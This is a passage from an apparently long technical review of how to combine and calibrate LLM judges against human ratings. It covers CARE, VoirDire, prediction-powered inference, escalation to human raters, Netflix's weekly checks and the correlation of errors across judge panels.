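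CARE-Tensor beat both the majority vote and the average on all six datasets with verdicts or preferences. Its biggest gain was on preferences between summaries, where it was right 81% of the time, compared with 60% for the majority vote and 68% for the average. CARE-SVD was the best method on two datasets, including Chatbot Arena, but did worse than the majority vote on three. Someone without human ratings therefore has a reason to prefer CARE-Tensor for such tasks, but would not know when CARE-SVD was better.

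The hidden confounders sometimes corresponded to recognizable features. On a dataset of peer reviews, one had a correlation of 0.49 with length. On a dataset of safety preferences, length was again the closest match, but the correlation was only 0.12. CARE-Tensor also accepted fewer empty answers than the majority vote did. When an answer contained only the words "Thought process:", the majority vote marked it correct 67% of the time and CARE-Tensor never did. With a "step by step" phrase, the difference was smaller, at 57% for the majority vote and 39% for CARE-Tensor.

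### Why scores alone cannot identify quality

Two of CARE's developers, Shin and Sala (2026), later showed why a method of this kind needs such strong assumptions. They proved in *VoirDire* that the judges' scores can be equally consistent with different accounts of what quality is. In an invented example of this problem, judge A responds mainly to length and judge B mainly to quality.

| Answer | Judge A | Judge B | Average |
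|---|---|---|---|
| Bad and short | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Bad and long | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Good and short | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Good and long | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A good short answer and a bad long one get the same average score. The scores alone fit the opposite account just as well, in which judge A responds mainly to quality, judge B responds mainly to length, and the labels of the two middle rows are swapped. Collecting thousands more answers with the same pattern of scores would not show which account is right.

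The theorem covers a whole range of such accounts. Suppose the list of judges' scores is x = uq + vc, where q is an answer's quality and c is its length. The lists u and v give the effects of quality and length on each judge. They are orthogonal and have length 1, and q and c are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. For any angle θ, we can define

u′ = u cos θ + v sin θ, v′ = −u sin θ + v cos θ,

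q′ = q cos θ + c sin θ, c′ = −q sin θ + c cos θ.

Multiplying out gives u′q′ + v′c′ = uq + vc, so the scores are the same. The new factors q′ and c′ are also independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The scores alone therefore cannot show whether u or u′ is the effect of quality.

The theorem assumes that the two factors are equally strong and normally distributed, so it doesn't refute CARE. CARE-SVD requires factors of different strengths, and CARE-Tensor uses patterns that normally distributed factors would not produce. Under these conditions, both methods can separate the factors, but they still need an assumption or some human ratings to identify which factor represents quality.

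### VoirDire: testing the judges with rewritten answers

VoirDire gets the missing information by changing an answer's surface features, keeping the content the same as far as possible, and recording how each judge's score changes. Some changes are mechanical, such as putting the text inside XML tags or swapping the positions of two answers. For others, a small Llama model makes the text more concise or turns bullet points into prose. A program then checks that the rewrite keeps all the numbers, the same number of negations and most of the original words.

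For each pair of original and rewritten answers, let Δ be the list of changes in the judges' scores. VoirDire averages these changes over M pairs in a matrix:

G = (1/M) × Σ ΔΔᵀ.

Each entry of G is the average product of two judges' changes, so it is large if the rewrites move both judges' scores a lot in a consistent way. The next step reduces the part of each answer's scores that resembles these changes:

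x̃ = x − α × Gx/λ.

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of G, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. At α = 1, the correction completely removes the combination of scores that the rewrites move most. Finally, VoirDire chooses the weights w that maximize

Var(wᵀx̃) / (wᵀGw + ρ‖w‖²).

The numerator is the variance of the final scores, so it favors weights that distinguish between answers. The denominator penalizes weights that make the final score sensitive to the rewrites, and ρ discourages extreme weights. VoirDire then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

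In the two-judge example, making an answer longer without improving it raises judge A's score by 2 and judge B's by 1. Every Δ is therefore (2, 1), the rows of G are (4, 2) and (2, 1), and λ is 5. With α = 1, the correction subtracts (2A + B)/5 × (2, 1) from each pair of scores. The best weights are −1 for judge A and 2 for judge B.

| Answer | Original scores | Corrected scores | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
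| Bad and short | 4, 4 | −0.8, 1.6 | 4 |
| Bad and long | 6, 5 | −0.8, 1.6 | 4 |
| Good and short | 5, 6 | −1.4, 2.8 | 7 |
| Good and long | 7, 7 | −1.4, 2.8 | 7 |

Length no longer affects the combined score. If judge A, rather than judge B, had responded mainly to quality, the original scores could have been the same, but the rewrites would have moved judge A's score by 1 and judge B's by 2. VoirDire would then have chosen a weight of 2 for judge A and −1 for judge B.

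The example works because length and quality affect the judges in different proportions. If both factors raised the two judges' scores equally, removing the effect of length would remove the effect of quality too. VoirDire therefore can't correct a bias that affects the judges in exactly the same proportions as quality does.

### VoirDire's results

Shin and Sala tested VoirDire on 12 datasets, using 11 judges for numerical scores and 20 for verdicts and preferences. Like CARE's judges, these were small models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. VoirDire had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. Its biggest gain was in predicting the star ratings of Yelp reviews, where its average error was 0.51 stars, compared with 0.69 for CARE and 1.09 for the plain average.

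The table shows accuracy on the other six datasets. CARE was better on CivilComments, which asks whether online comments are toxic.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Average | Better version of CARE | VoirDire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.517 | 0.551 | 0.596 | 0.646 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.577 | 0.596 | 0.605 | 0.658 |
| LIAR2 | 0.678 | 0.665 | 0.670 | 0.686 |
| HelpSteer3 | 0.490 | 0.517 | 0.592 | 0.610 |
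| CivilComments | 0.702 | 0.715 | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.613 | 0.594 | 0.624 |

On Chatbot Arena, VoirDire raised accuracy from 0.517 with a majority vote to 0.646, but the majority vote was barely better than random guessing, which would reach 0.5. The judges may have done worse because they received their prompts as plain text, without the conversation format that chat models are trained on. Using a strong judge can help far more than finding a better way to combine weak ones. On MT-Bench, VoirDire matched 62% of human votes with 20 judges. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 alone matched 85% of a somewhat different set of votes, with ties excluded.

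The improvement on Chatbot Arena came entirely from the weights. With the new weights and uncorrected scores, accuracy was 0.649, slightly higher than with the full method. The correction helped on Yelp, where it cut the error from 1.03 to 0.51 stars. But it doesn't help every aggregator. When Shin and Sala applied the same correction before taking a plain average, the error on Yelp rose from 1.09 to 1.61 stars.

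The weights may help partly by reducing the influence of poor judges. Judges whose scores moved more after a rewrite tended to agree less with the human ratings, and VoirDire generally gave them less weight. On the preference datasets, one of the changes swapped the two answers, which exposes judges that favor an answer because of its position. A developer could address that bias more simply by having each judge score both orders, as in the MT-Bench study, but Shin and Sala do not report how VoirDire compares with this method.

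### How much VoirDire depends on human labels

VoirDire doesn't need human labels to create the rewrites or calculate G, but Shin and Sala used labeled validation data to choose the types of rewrite and the settings for α and ρ. They set aside 10% of each dataset with numerical scores and 15% of each of the others. For Chatbot Arena, this was about 750 human votes, which they used to choose five types of rewrite out of 43. They also tuned CARE on validation data, following its developers' procedure.

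With that many votes, a developer could fit weights for the judges directly, as Zhu and colleagues did with a few hundred ratings. Shin and Sala did not compare VoirDire with weights learned from the same labels, so their results don't show that rewriting answers is a better use of those labels.

Their procedure may also make the results look slightly too good. They randomly split each dataset five times and chose the configuration that did best on average across the five validation sets. A validation vote in one split could be a test vote in another. On Chatbot Arena, roughly half of the test votes in each split would also have influenced the choice of configuration.

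The method needs few rewrites, because accuracy stopped improving much after 32 to 64 pairs per type. With 32 pairs, five types of rewrite and 20 judges, VoirDire needs 3,200 extra judgments, not counting the types that the researchers tried and rejected.

### Whether the rewrites change only surface features

The method relies on rewrites that leave quality unchanged, which are hard to produce. In one of the paper's own examples, a Yelp reviewer wrote "I love the outside patio and bar area", and the concise version called the area "nice". The rewrite passed the automatic checks, but a judge predicting the reviewer's star rating would be right to lower its score. VoirDire would treat the lower score as bias. Shin and Sala show that more pairs don't remove such errors, because the method learns the wrong pattern more precisely.

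VoirDire can reduce biases that the rewrites didn't directly target. In a test with decorative formatting such as emojis, the combined score changed by an average of 0.30 points with VoirDire, compared with 0.51 with a plain average and 0.42 with CARE. When the researchers calibrated VoirDire on other kinds of formatting, such as numbered lists, it kept 72% to 81% of its advantage over a simpler statistical method. But a small change in score doesn't by itself show that a method works well, because a system that gave every answer the same score wouldn't react to formatting either.

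People share some of the judges' biases, such as the preference for long answers found in *AlpacaFarm*, so a developer trying to predict human preferences also has to decide which biases to remove. If judges favor long answers only slightly more than people do, removing the influence of length completely could make the predictions worse. Validation labels reduce this risk by letting the developer reject a correction that lowers agreement with people. On three of Shin and Sala's 12 datasets, α = 0 did best on the validation data. This setting leaves the judges' scores uncorrected and uses the rewrites only to choose the weights.

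## The case for one good judge and a sample of human ratings

Even VoirDire relied on human ratings to choose its settings. If a developer has to collect ratings anyway, some researchers would use them to train or choose one good judge and to measure how far off its scores are. Another judge will probably repeat many of the panel's mistakes, whereas each new human rating is a direct observation of human preferences. The developer can also use human ratings to correct a judge without knowing why it is wrong. For example, if the judge scores answers half a point too high on average, the developer can subtract half a point.

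### One trained judge against eight untrained ones

*LLMAdBench* compares a trained judge with a panel on the same task. The researchers took 258 chatbot conversations and inserted an advertisement into each answer at one of four places: before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared all six pairs of the four versions, once with the ad marked as sponsored and once with no label. For each comparison they answered six questions, such as which version reads more smoothly and which they prefer overall, with ties allowed. This produced 18,576 human judgments.

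Eight large models from different developers answered the same questions with no training on the task. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 80% of the human judgments. They used direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the verdict the annotator chose relative to those the annotator rejected. The table shows how often each judge exactly matched the human verdict on the other 20%. Random guessing would match it a third of the time.

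| Judge | Ad labeled | Ad unlabeled |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight large models | 46.4% | 48.7% |
| Best of the eight | 48.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50.3% (GPT-5.4) |
| Majority vote of the eight | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |

The small model started out worse than all eight large ones and finished 2.7 and 5.3 points ahead of their majority vote. It improved partly by learning when people call a tie. For unlabeled ads, it recognized 53% of the ties, while GPT-5.4 recognized 3%.

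The large models' judgments differed considerably, with an average kappa between two models of 0.40 for labeled ads and 0.38 for unlabeled ones. But voting could not remove a preference that almost all of them shared. They favored an ad at the end of the answer, with or without a label, whereas people preferred an unlabeled ad late in the answer itself.

The trained model's lead may be smaller on new conversations. According to the paper's main text, no conversation appeared in both the training and test data. However, the reported accuracies for labeled ads imply that the number of test items ranged from 550 to 656 across the six questions, whereas holding out whole conversations would have given every question the same number. If the researchers instead split individual judgments at random, the model could have trained on people's answers to five questions about a pair before predicting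 the sixth.

The trained model's lead also depends on the question. When people said which version they preferred overall, it matched 53.6% of their verdicts on labeled ads, slightly below GPT-5.4's 55.1%. On unlabeled ads it matched 59.1%, compared with 55.3% for the best large model, Kimi K3.

The trained model learned from about 7,400 human judgments in each condition and the panel learned from none, so the experiment doesn't show that one judge is better than eight when both have the same human data. Fitting weights for the eight judges to that data would have been a fairer test, but the researchers tried only a plain vote.

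### Correcting a judge's average

A developer who only wants to know how good a system is on average doesn't need the right score for every answer. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a few human ratings to correct the average of many judge scores:

estimate = (mean judge score on N unrated answers) + (mean of human score − judge score on n rated answers).

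Suppose a judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers. The developer draws another 200 answers at random from the same source, and both the judge and people rate them.

| | People approve | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 134 | 24 |
| Judge rejects | 6 | 36 |

People approve 140 of the 200 answers (70%), and the judge approves 158 (79%). The mean difference is −9 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 9 = 71%.

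The 200 human ratings alone would have given an estimate of 70%, with a 95% margin of error of 6.4 points. The corrected estimate has a smaller margin, 5.3 points, because in this example the difference between the judge's and the human's rating of the same answer varies less than the human ratings do.

With a very poor judge, the differences vary more than the ratings, and the correction makes the estimate less precise. The remedy is to mix the two estimates, giving the corrected one a weight of λ and the plain human average a weight of 1 − λ. The best weight is

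λ = Cov(human, judge) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(judge)).

In the example, λ is 0.69, the estimate is 70.7% and the margin falls to 5.0 points. Getting the same margin from human ratings alone would take about 325 of them.

With the best weight on the judge's scores and an unlimited supply of them, n human ratings give as precise an estimate as n/(1 − ρ²) human ratings would without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's.

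| Correlation between judge and people | What 200 human ratings are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 392 |
| 0.8 | 556 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

The gain is small unless the judge is quite accurate. At a correlation of 0.40, which LLM-Rubric reached on conversations with a simulated user, 200 human ratings would be worth 238. High agreement doesn't guarantee a gain either. If people approve 90% of answers and a judge approves 90% at random, the two agree 82% of the time, but their correlation is zero, so the judge's scores are useless.

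The method corrects the average score but not the scores of individual answers, so it can't help a developer pick the better of two answers or train a model on those scores.

### The limit when the judge is weaker than the model

Correction matters most when the model under test is better than the judge. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Models A and B get the same 80 right, but A gets 5 more right and B gets 10 more. The judge marks only those extra correct answers wrong, because the models' other answers all match its own. It therefore gives A a score of 95 and B a score of 90, although B is better. A panel would make the same error if its majority were wrong on the 20 questions this judge gets wrong.

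Human ratings can correct the scores, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that in this situation a judge saves at most half of the ratings. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- Each answer gets a score of 0 or 1, for example because people either accept or reject it.
- The judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than people accept the model's answers.
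- The developer draws the answers for people to rate at random and wants an unbiased estimate of the model's average score.
- The method uses only the scores and does not analyze the prompts or answers themselves.

Under these assumptions, ρ² is at most one half, so 200 human ratings combined with the judge's scores give an estimate at most as precise as 400 human ratings alone, however many answers the judge scores. Dorner and colleagues also proved that no other unbiased method can beat prediction-powered inference with the best weight.

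For example, if people accept 900 of 1,000 answers and the judge agrees with them on 90% of the answers, it makes 100 mistakes. The most useful judge with that agreement rate catches all 100 bad answers and makes all its mistakes by rejecting good ones. It then rejects 200 answers, so its approvals are always right but its rejections are right only half the time. In this case ρ² is 0.44, and 200 human ratings combined with the judge are as informative as 360 without it.

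The general argument compares the judge's mistakes with the variation in people's verdicts. Let b be the share of answers that people accept, so the variance of their verdicts is b(1 − b). Replace each of the judge's verdicts with r, the share of answers with that verdict that people accept. The average squared error of this prediction is the mean of r(1 − r), and the average probability it gives to the wrong verdict is twice as large. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge agrees with people no more often than people accept the answers, that probability is at least 1 − b. The squared error is then at least (1 − b)/2, so

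ρ² ≤ 1 − ((1 − b)/2) / (b(1 − b)) = 1 − 1/(2b) ≤ 1/2.

A good model makes few mistakes, so its ratings vary little, and a judge that errs as often as the model leaves at least half of that variation unexplained. The limit is looser for a better judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each human rating can be worth up to four. A judge can therefore save more human ratings when judging is much easier than answering, or when the model under test is weak.

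The theorem often doesn't apply to preferences, because a model may win only about half its comparisons, and a judge can easily be right more often than that. The savings may still be small. If people and the judge each choose the model half the time, and they agree on a share a of comparisons, their correlation is 2a − 1. The judge must then agree with people 85% of the time to double the value of the ratings. GPT-4 reached that in the 2023 MT-Bench study, with ties excluded. With the 67% agreement of the best judges on DSArena, 200 ratings combined with the judge would be worth only as much as 226 ratings alone.

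Dorner and colleagues measured the possible gains on two benchmarks. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 judged six models and never doubled the value of the human ratings, though it came close for some models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the value more than doubled only when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its final verdicts always helped. With probabilities, Llama 3.1 405B slightly more than doubled the value of the ratings when judging the weaker Llama 3 70B, but not when judging the stronger Claude 3.5.

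Other methods make stronger assumptions about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate and can let them vary by type of output. With reliable advance knowledge of those rates, a method could beat the limit, since the theorem covers methods that have to estimate them from the sample.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

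Some developers need a reliable verdict on each answer, which a corrected average can't give them. They can accept the judge's high-confidence verdicts and get a second opinion on the rest. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this with a chain of models, starting with a cheap judge and moving to a stronger one when confidence is low. The developer chooses a level of agreement with people, and the method guarantees that level for the verdicts it accepts. On a subset of Chatbot Arena where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement, the method guaranteed more than 80% while deciding almost 80% of the comparisons, even with small models such as Mistral-7B. A developer can send the undecided comparisons to people.

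A guarantee of this kind needs human ratings to set the confidence threshold. Suppose people have rated 400 comparisons. The judge is at least 90% confident on 250 of them and agrees with people on 215, or 86%, so the developer can be 95% sure that the true agreement rate is above 82%. If the threshold is lowered to 80% confidence, the judge decides 310 comparisons and agrees with people on 254, or about 82%, and the developer can be 95% sure only that the true rate is above 78%. If the target is 80% agreement, only the 90% threshold meets it with that level of certainty.

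The guarantee covers average agreement across all accepted verdicts, so agreement could be much lower on, say, medical questions. It also holds only while new comparisons resemble the ones that people rated. Dorner and colleagues add that leaving out the uncertain cases can bias a ranking, because the judge's confidence may be low more often for some models' answers than for others'. Having people rate those cases avoids this problem but costs far more than correcting an average, since the uncertain fifth of 10,000 comparisons would need 2,000 human ratings, ten times as many as in the earlier example.

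### Weekly human checks at Netflix

A judge that matches people today may stop matching them when the material changes. Netflix has described how it checks for this in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) and in a post on its technology blog on October 14, 2026. One of its models writes short explanations of why a viewer might like a title, and another judges them. During its experiments, the system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. If the judge rejects an explanation, the writing model gets up to three more attempts, using the judge's reasons as instructions. If the last attempt also fails, Netflix shows no explanation.

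Netflix started with about 900 explanations that people had marked as pass or fail, with a written reason for each fail. It used them to revise the judge's rubric, checking the judge's reasons as well as its verdicts because a wrong reason would mislead the writing model.

In each week of the experiments, at least three people rated each of about 300 explanations, with extra weight on newer titles. Their majority verdict served as the correct answer. Kong and colleagues then scored the judge and each person against that majority and required

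judge's score ≥ mean of the people's scores − 2 × their standard deviation.

If three people catch 84%, 90% and 96% of the bad explanations, the mean is 90% and the standard deviation is 6 points. The judge must catch at least 78%, which is two standard deviations below the mean. The margin widens in weeks when people disagree more, so the judge isn't penalized for cases that people also find hard. But one careless rater can make the test very easy. If the three people catch 65%, 94% and 96%, the judge needs to catch only about 50%.

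The judge passed every week of a five-week trial with tens of millions of users, so the procedure for retuning it never ran. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that months of experiments can't show how the system would perform under changes over years. They also don't report the judge's actual accuracy.

Even though the judge passed, reviewers doing the weekly ratings found explanations that met every criterion but were still confusing, and comparisons between stand-up specials that had similar tags but very different cultural contexts. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese summary of the blog post, adds that a single vague adjective such as "exciting" could satisfy a criterion. When such a problem recurred, Netflix revised the instructions for both its raters and its judge. The blog post advises keeping people involved by design, because automatic evaluation that nobody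 audits offers no guarantees about its verdicts.

### The reply from supporters of panels

Supporters of panels can point out that finding a good judge takes human ratings too. Suppose two judges match people on 70% and 67% of answers, and on 30% of answers exactly one of them matches. A test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about 2,600 human ratings. A ten-point difference needs only about 235. With a few hundred ratings, a developer can therefore rule out a bad judge but can't reliably find the best of several similar ones. But choosing the wrong one among similar judges lowers agreement with people only slightly.

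Voting avoids having to choose one judge, as in the 2024 panel study. On both kinds of ad in LLMAdBench, the worst large model was about four points less accurate than the best, while the majority vote was within 0.3 points of the best. On average, a model picked at random would have been about 1.6 points less accurate than the vote.

Training a judge takes more ratings than choosing one, and the trained judge may go out of date. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) say that trained judges are often preferred to prompted frontier models because they perform better at a smaller size and resist common biases better. But the researchers question how well trained judges will handle answers from newer models and questions unlike those in their training data. A panel of prompted models has no judge-training data to go out of date, although any weights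 fitted to combine the models' scores can.

Several verdicts can also save human effort. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, used judges to flag faulty outputs for its analysts, but only 0.6% of the flags were correct. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports that the company then ran each judge several times and flagged an output only if every run failed it. It also softened the rubrics and chose a suitable model for each judge. These changes raised the share of correct flags to 49%, and the judges still caught every case in a synthetic set of the worst failures. The abstract doesn't separate the effect of the repeated runs from that of the other two changes. Netflix's system also uses more than one judge, with each tuned separately for one of three criteria, and it can require an explanation to pass all three.

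A developer can also combine the two approaches by using a panel's average score in prediction-powered inference in place of one judge's score. Suppose the panel raises the correlation with human ratings from 0.60 to 0.65. With the panel, 200 human ratings give the same precision as about 222 with the single judge. At 7.3 minutes per rating, as in Feng and colleagues' study, and the $35 an hour that Zheng and colleagues paid, the 22 ratings saved are worth about $94. A panel that has to score 10,200 answers to save that amount is worth using only if the extra judges together cost less than about one cent per answer.

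## How independent the judges' errors are

A panel is worth using only if its members make different mistakes. Studies of real panels consistently find that judges' errors overlap heavily, but their results differ on whether a panel can still outperform its best member.

### The effective number of votes

Suppose each of k judges makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have the correlation r. The variance of the summed errors is k variances of σ² plus k(k − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

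(kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²)/k² = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

The average of m independent judges would have the variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would do as well as the panel:

m = k/(1 + (k − 1)r).

The effective number of votes from k judges is k/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the correlation between their errors. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people from the same neighborhood tend to give similar answers. It gives k votes when r is 0 and one vote when r is 1. For nine judges with an error correlation of 0.391, it gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Averaging the nine judges' scores then reduces a typical error of 1.5 points only to 1.5/√2.18, or about 1.0, compared with 0.5 if their errors were independent.

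As k grows, m approaches 1/r, which is 2.56 in this example. Adding any number of judges with the same correlation would therefore raise m by less than half a vote. For judges that give verdicts instead of scores, r is the correlation between two judges' lists of results, where 1 marks an error and 0 a correct verdict.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

The 0.391 figure comes from Kohli, whose panel had nine judges from seven model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The judges labeled 1,000 items from each of three language inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Each item in these datasets has labels from 100 people, and the most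 common label counts as correct. A fourth dataset, RewardBench, has pairs of AI answers with a fixed correct choice.

The last column of the table shows how often the majority was right in a simulation where each judge kept its own error rate but the judges erred independently on items of similar difficulty.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
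| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel scored 7 to 22 percentage points below the simulation. It scored lower than its best member on three datasets and higher on the fourth by a meaningless 0.2 points. However, Kohli identified the best judge after seeing the correct labels, and the best judge varied by dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI but reached only 68.3% on MNLI, which is the same task with different sentences. Anyone who picked Claude based on its SNLI results would have scored 3.7 points lower on MNLI than the panel.

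Unanimous labels were also less reliable than they might seem. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

Some of these mistakes are debatable. On 51 MNLI items, no judge chose the most common human label, but 36 of these items were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most. On average, 35% of the annotators chose the panel's answer. Kohli therefore repeated the calculation on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

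People's errors overlap too. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three inference datasets. Kohli draws the ten labels at random from the 100 for each item, so the overlap comes entirely from ambiguous items, on which many people choose something other than the most common label. By the same formula, the human error correlations are about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the judges. Ambiguity therefore explains part of the judges' overlap, but well under half of it on MNLI and SNLI.

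### What changes the overlap

Choosing judges from different developers helped very little. On MNLI, the average error correlation was 0.436 for two models from the same family and 0.389 for two from different families. The three pairs with the highest correlations were all from different families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 independent votes, compared with 2.09 for an average set of seven. The best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

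Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their error correlation from 0.391 to 0.456, which reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.94 independent votes. The panel's accuracy also fell, from 72.0% to 69.2%. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the outputs had almost no effect. An average set of five judges was equivalent to 1.96 independent votes, 90% of the figure for all nine.

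Kohli also tried to recover the shortfall by weighting the votes. Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, recovered 10.5% of it on AlphaNLI but lowered accuracy on MNLI. No other stable method did better. Weights designed to offset the correlations recovered 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI. Weighting the judges by their accuracy recovered almost nothing. Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the judges and that no weighting scheme can fix it.

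That conclusion is too strong, because accuracy weights could hardly have changed anything. On MNLI, the judges' accuracies ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%, so the four best judges have a combined weight of 2.78 and the five worst have 3.30. Such weights can't overturn a majority of five. They can only break ties, which occurred on 11 of the 1,000 items. Giving all the weight to the best judge would have recovered 46% of the shortfall on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Finding the best judge requires labeled data, as does weighting judges by accuracy.

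### Panels that beat their best member

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel with similar overlap that did beat all its members. The Amazon researchers had judges check whether a product's description supports a claim about it. For example, if the title includes "Silver Finish", a claim that the color is silver is correct, a claim that it is black is incorrect, and a claim about the weight is unknown. They used 21 judge configurations (seven models with three prompts each) to check 12,726 products in four languages.

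The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 configurations were equivalent to 21/(1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6, independent votes. Their majority vote was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the average configuration and 92.1% for the best. Using different models helped more than using different prompts. Three different models with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%.

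The panel had an unfair advantage because it helped decide which labels were correct. Each product came with a label from the program that generated it. If the panel's majority vote matched that label, as it did for 88.9% of products, the researchers accepted the label without human review. An expert decided the rest. The panel was therefore right by definition on the products that skipped review, and any judge that disagreed with it there was counted as wrong.

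An audit of 400 accepted labels helps estimate the size of this advantage. The auditor rejected none of the 100 unanimous labels and 12 of the other 300, which implies that the panel was wrong on another 2.1% of all products. Counting those errors would lower its accuracy to about 93.1%. The best configuration's accuracy could rise or fall, depending on how often it disagreed with the panel on those products, but it would need to be right on about three quarters of them to catch up. The panel is therefore probably still more accurate, though probably by less than three points.

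Liu and colleagues report a gain from combining judges whose errors overlapped even more. Their method, JudgeMoE, learns from human ratings how much weight to give each judge on each answer. Its six judges had an average error correlation of 0.78, which by the formula makes them worth only 1.2 independent votes. The gain depended on the learned weights. With equal weights, the six judges together matched human ratings less well on average than the best single judge. With learned weights they did better than that judge, though not conclusively.

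### Why the results differ

The Amazon panel and Kohli's had nearly the same error correlation, so the effective number of votes can't explain why only the Amazon panel gained. Several other differences between the panels may matter.

A panel's average can be less accurate than its best judge. If nine judges are each typically off by 1.5 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.391, their average is off by about 1.0, so a single judge that is typically off by 0.8 would do better alone. With a correlation of 0.78, the average is off by 1.35, and a judge only slightly better than the others would beat it. This could explain SNLI, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 6.5 points ahead of the panel. It doesn't explain MNLI, where the best judge led the average judge by about four points, much as in the Amazon study, yet the panel gained almost nothing over the best judge.

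The formula describes the error of an average score. It does not determine how often a majority is right, even when every judge is equally accurate, because that also depends on how the judges' errors overlap. In the invented example below, panels X and Y each have three judges, A, B and C, that check four answers.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
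| Wrong judges in panel X | A, B, C | A | B | C | 3 of 4 |
| Wrong judges in panel Y | None | A, B | A, C | B, C | 1 of 4 |

In both panels, every judge is wrong on half the answers, and any two judges are wrong together on a quarter of them, as they would be if their errors were independent. The error correlation is therefore 0 and both panels count as three independent votes, but Panel X's majority is right three times as often as the other panel's. Panel X does better because its judges fail either alone, when the other two outvote the error, or all at once, when the third error does no further harm because two are enough to make the majority wrong.

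How independent the judges' errors are seems to depend partly on the task. It is usually clear from the text whether a product description mentions a silver finish, but whether one sentence contradicts another depends more on where people draw the line, and Kohli's judges drew it in a different place than people did. Wrong "contradiction" labels accounted for 51% of the MNLI items that every judge got wrong, although "contradiction" was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items. Voting can't correct this tendency when the whole panel shares it. Predicting preferences is probably more like sentence inference than like checking product descriptions, because people often disagree about which answer is better. None of Kohli's datasets tests this directly, since the correct choices in RewardBench are fixed in advance.

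Voting discards information about how confident each judge is. If three judges give answer A probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05 of being better, A wins the vote two to one, but its average probability is 0.38. Kohli argues that using probabilities would not overcome the correlations between judges' errors, but did not test this. JudgeMoE used probabilities and saw gains, but so did the Amazon panel, which only voted, so a panel can gain without probabilities.

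*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that noise in the human ratings makes judges' errors look more correlated than they are. Suppose nine judges make independent errors with variance 1, and each answer has one human rating that differs from the average opinion by a random amount, also with variance 1. When a researcher subtracts that rating from the judges' scores, the same random amount enters every judge's measured error. The measured errors then have variance 2 and covariance 1, so their correlation is 0.5. With that correlation, the formula gives 1.8 independent votes, although the true number is nine.

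Noise in the human scores for summaries and chat replies could account for part of JudgeMoE's 0.78. Kohli's figures are less affected because 100 people labeled each item. Afrin and Shihab also derive a correction that needs two independent ratings of every answer. The researcher measures one judge's errors against the first rating and the other judge's errors against the second, so the noise in the ratings cancels out of the covariance on average.

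### Mistakes that no judge catches

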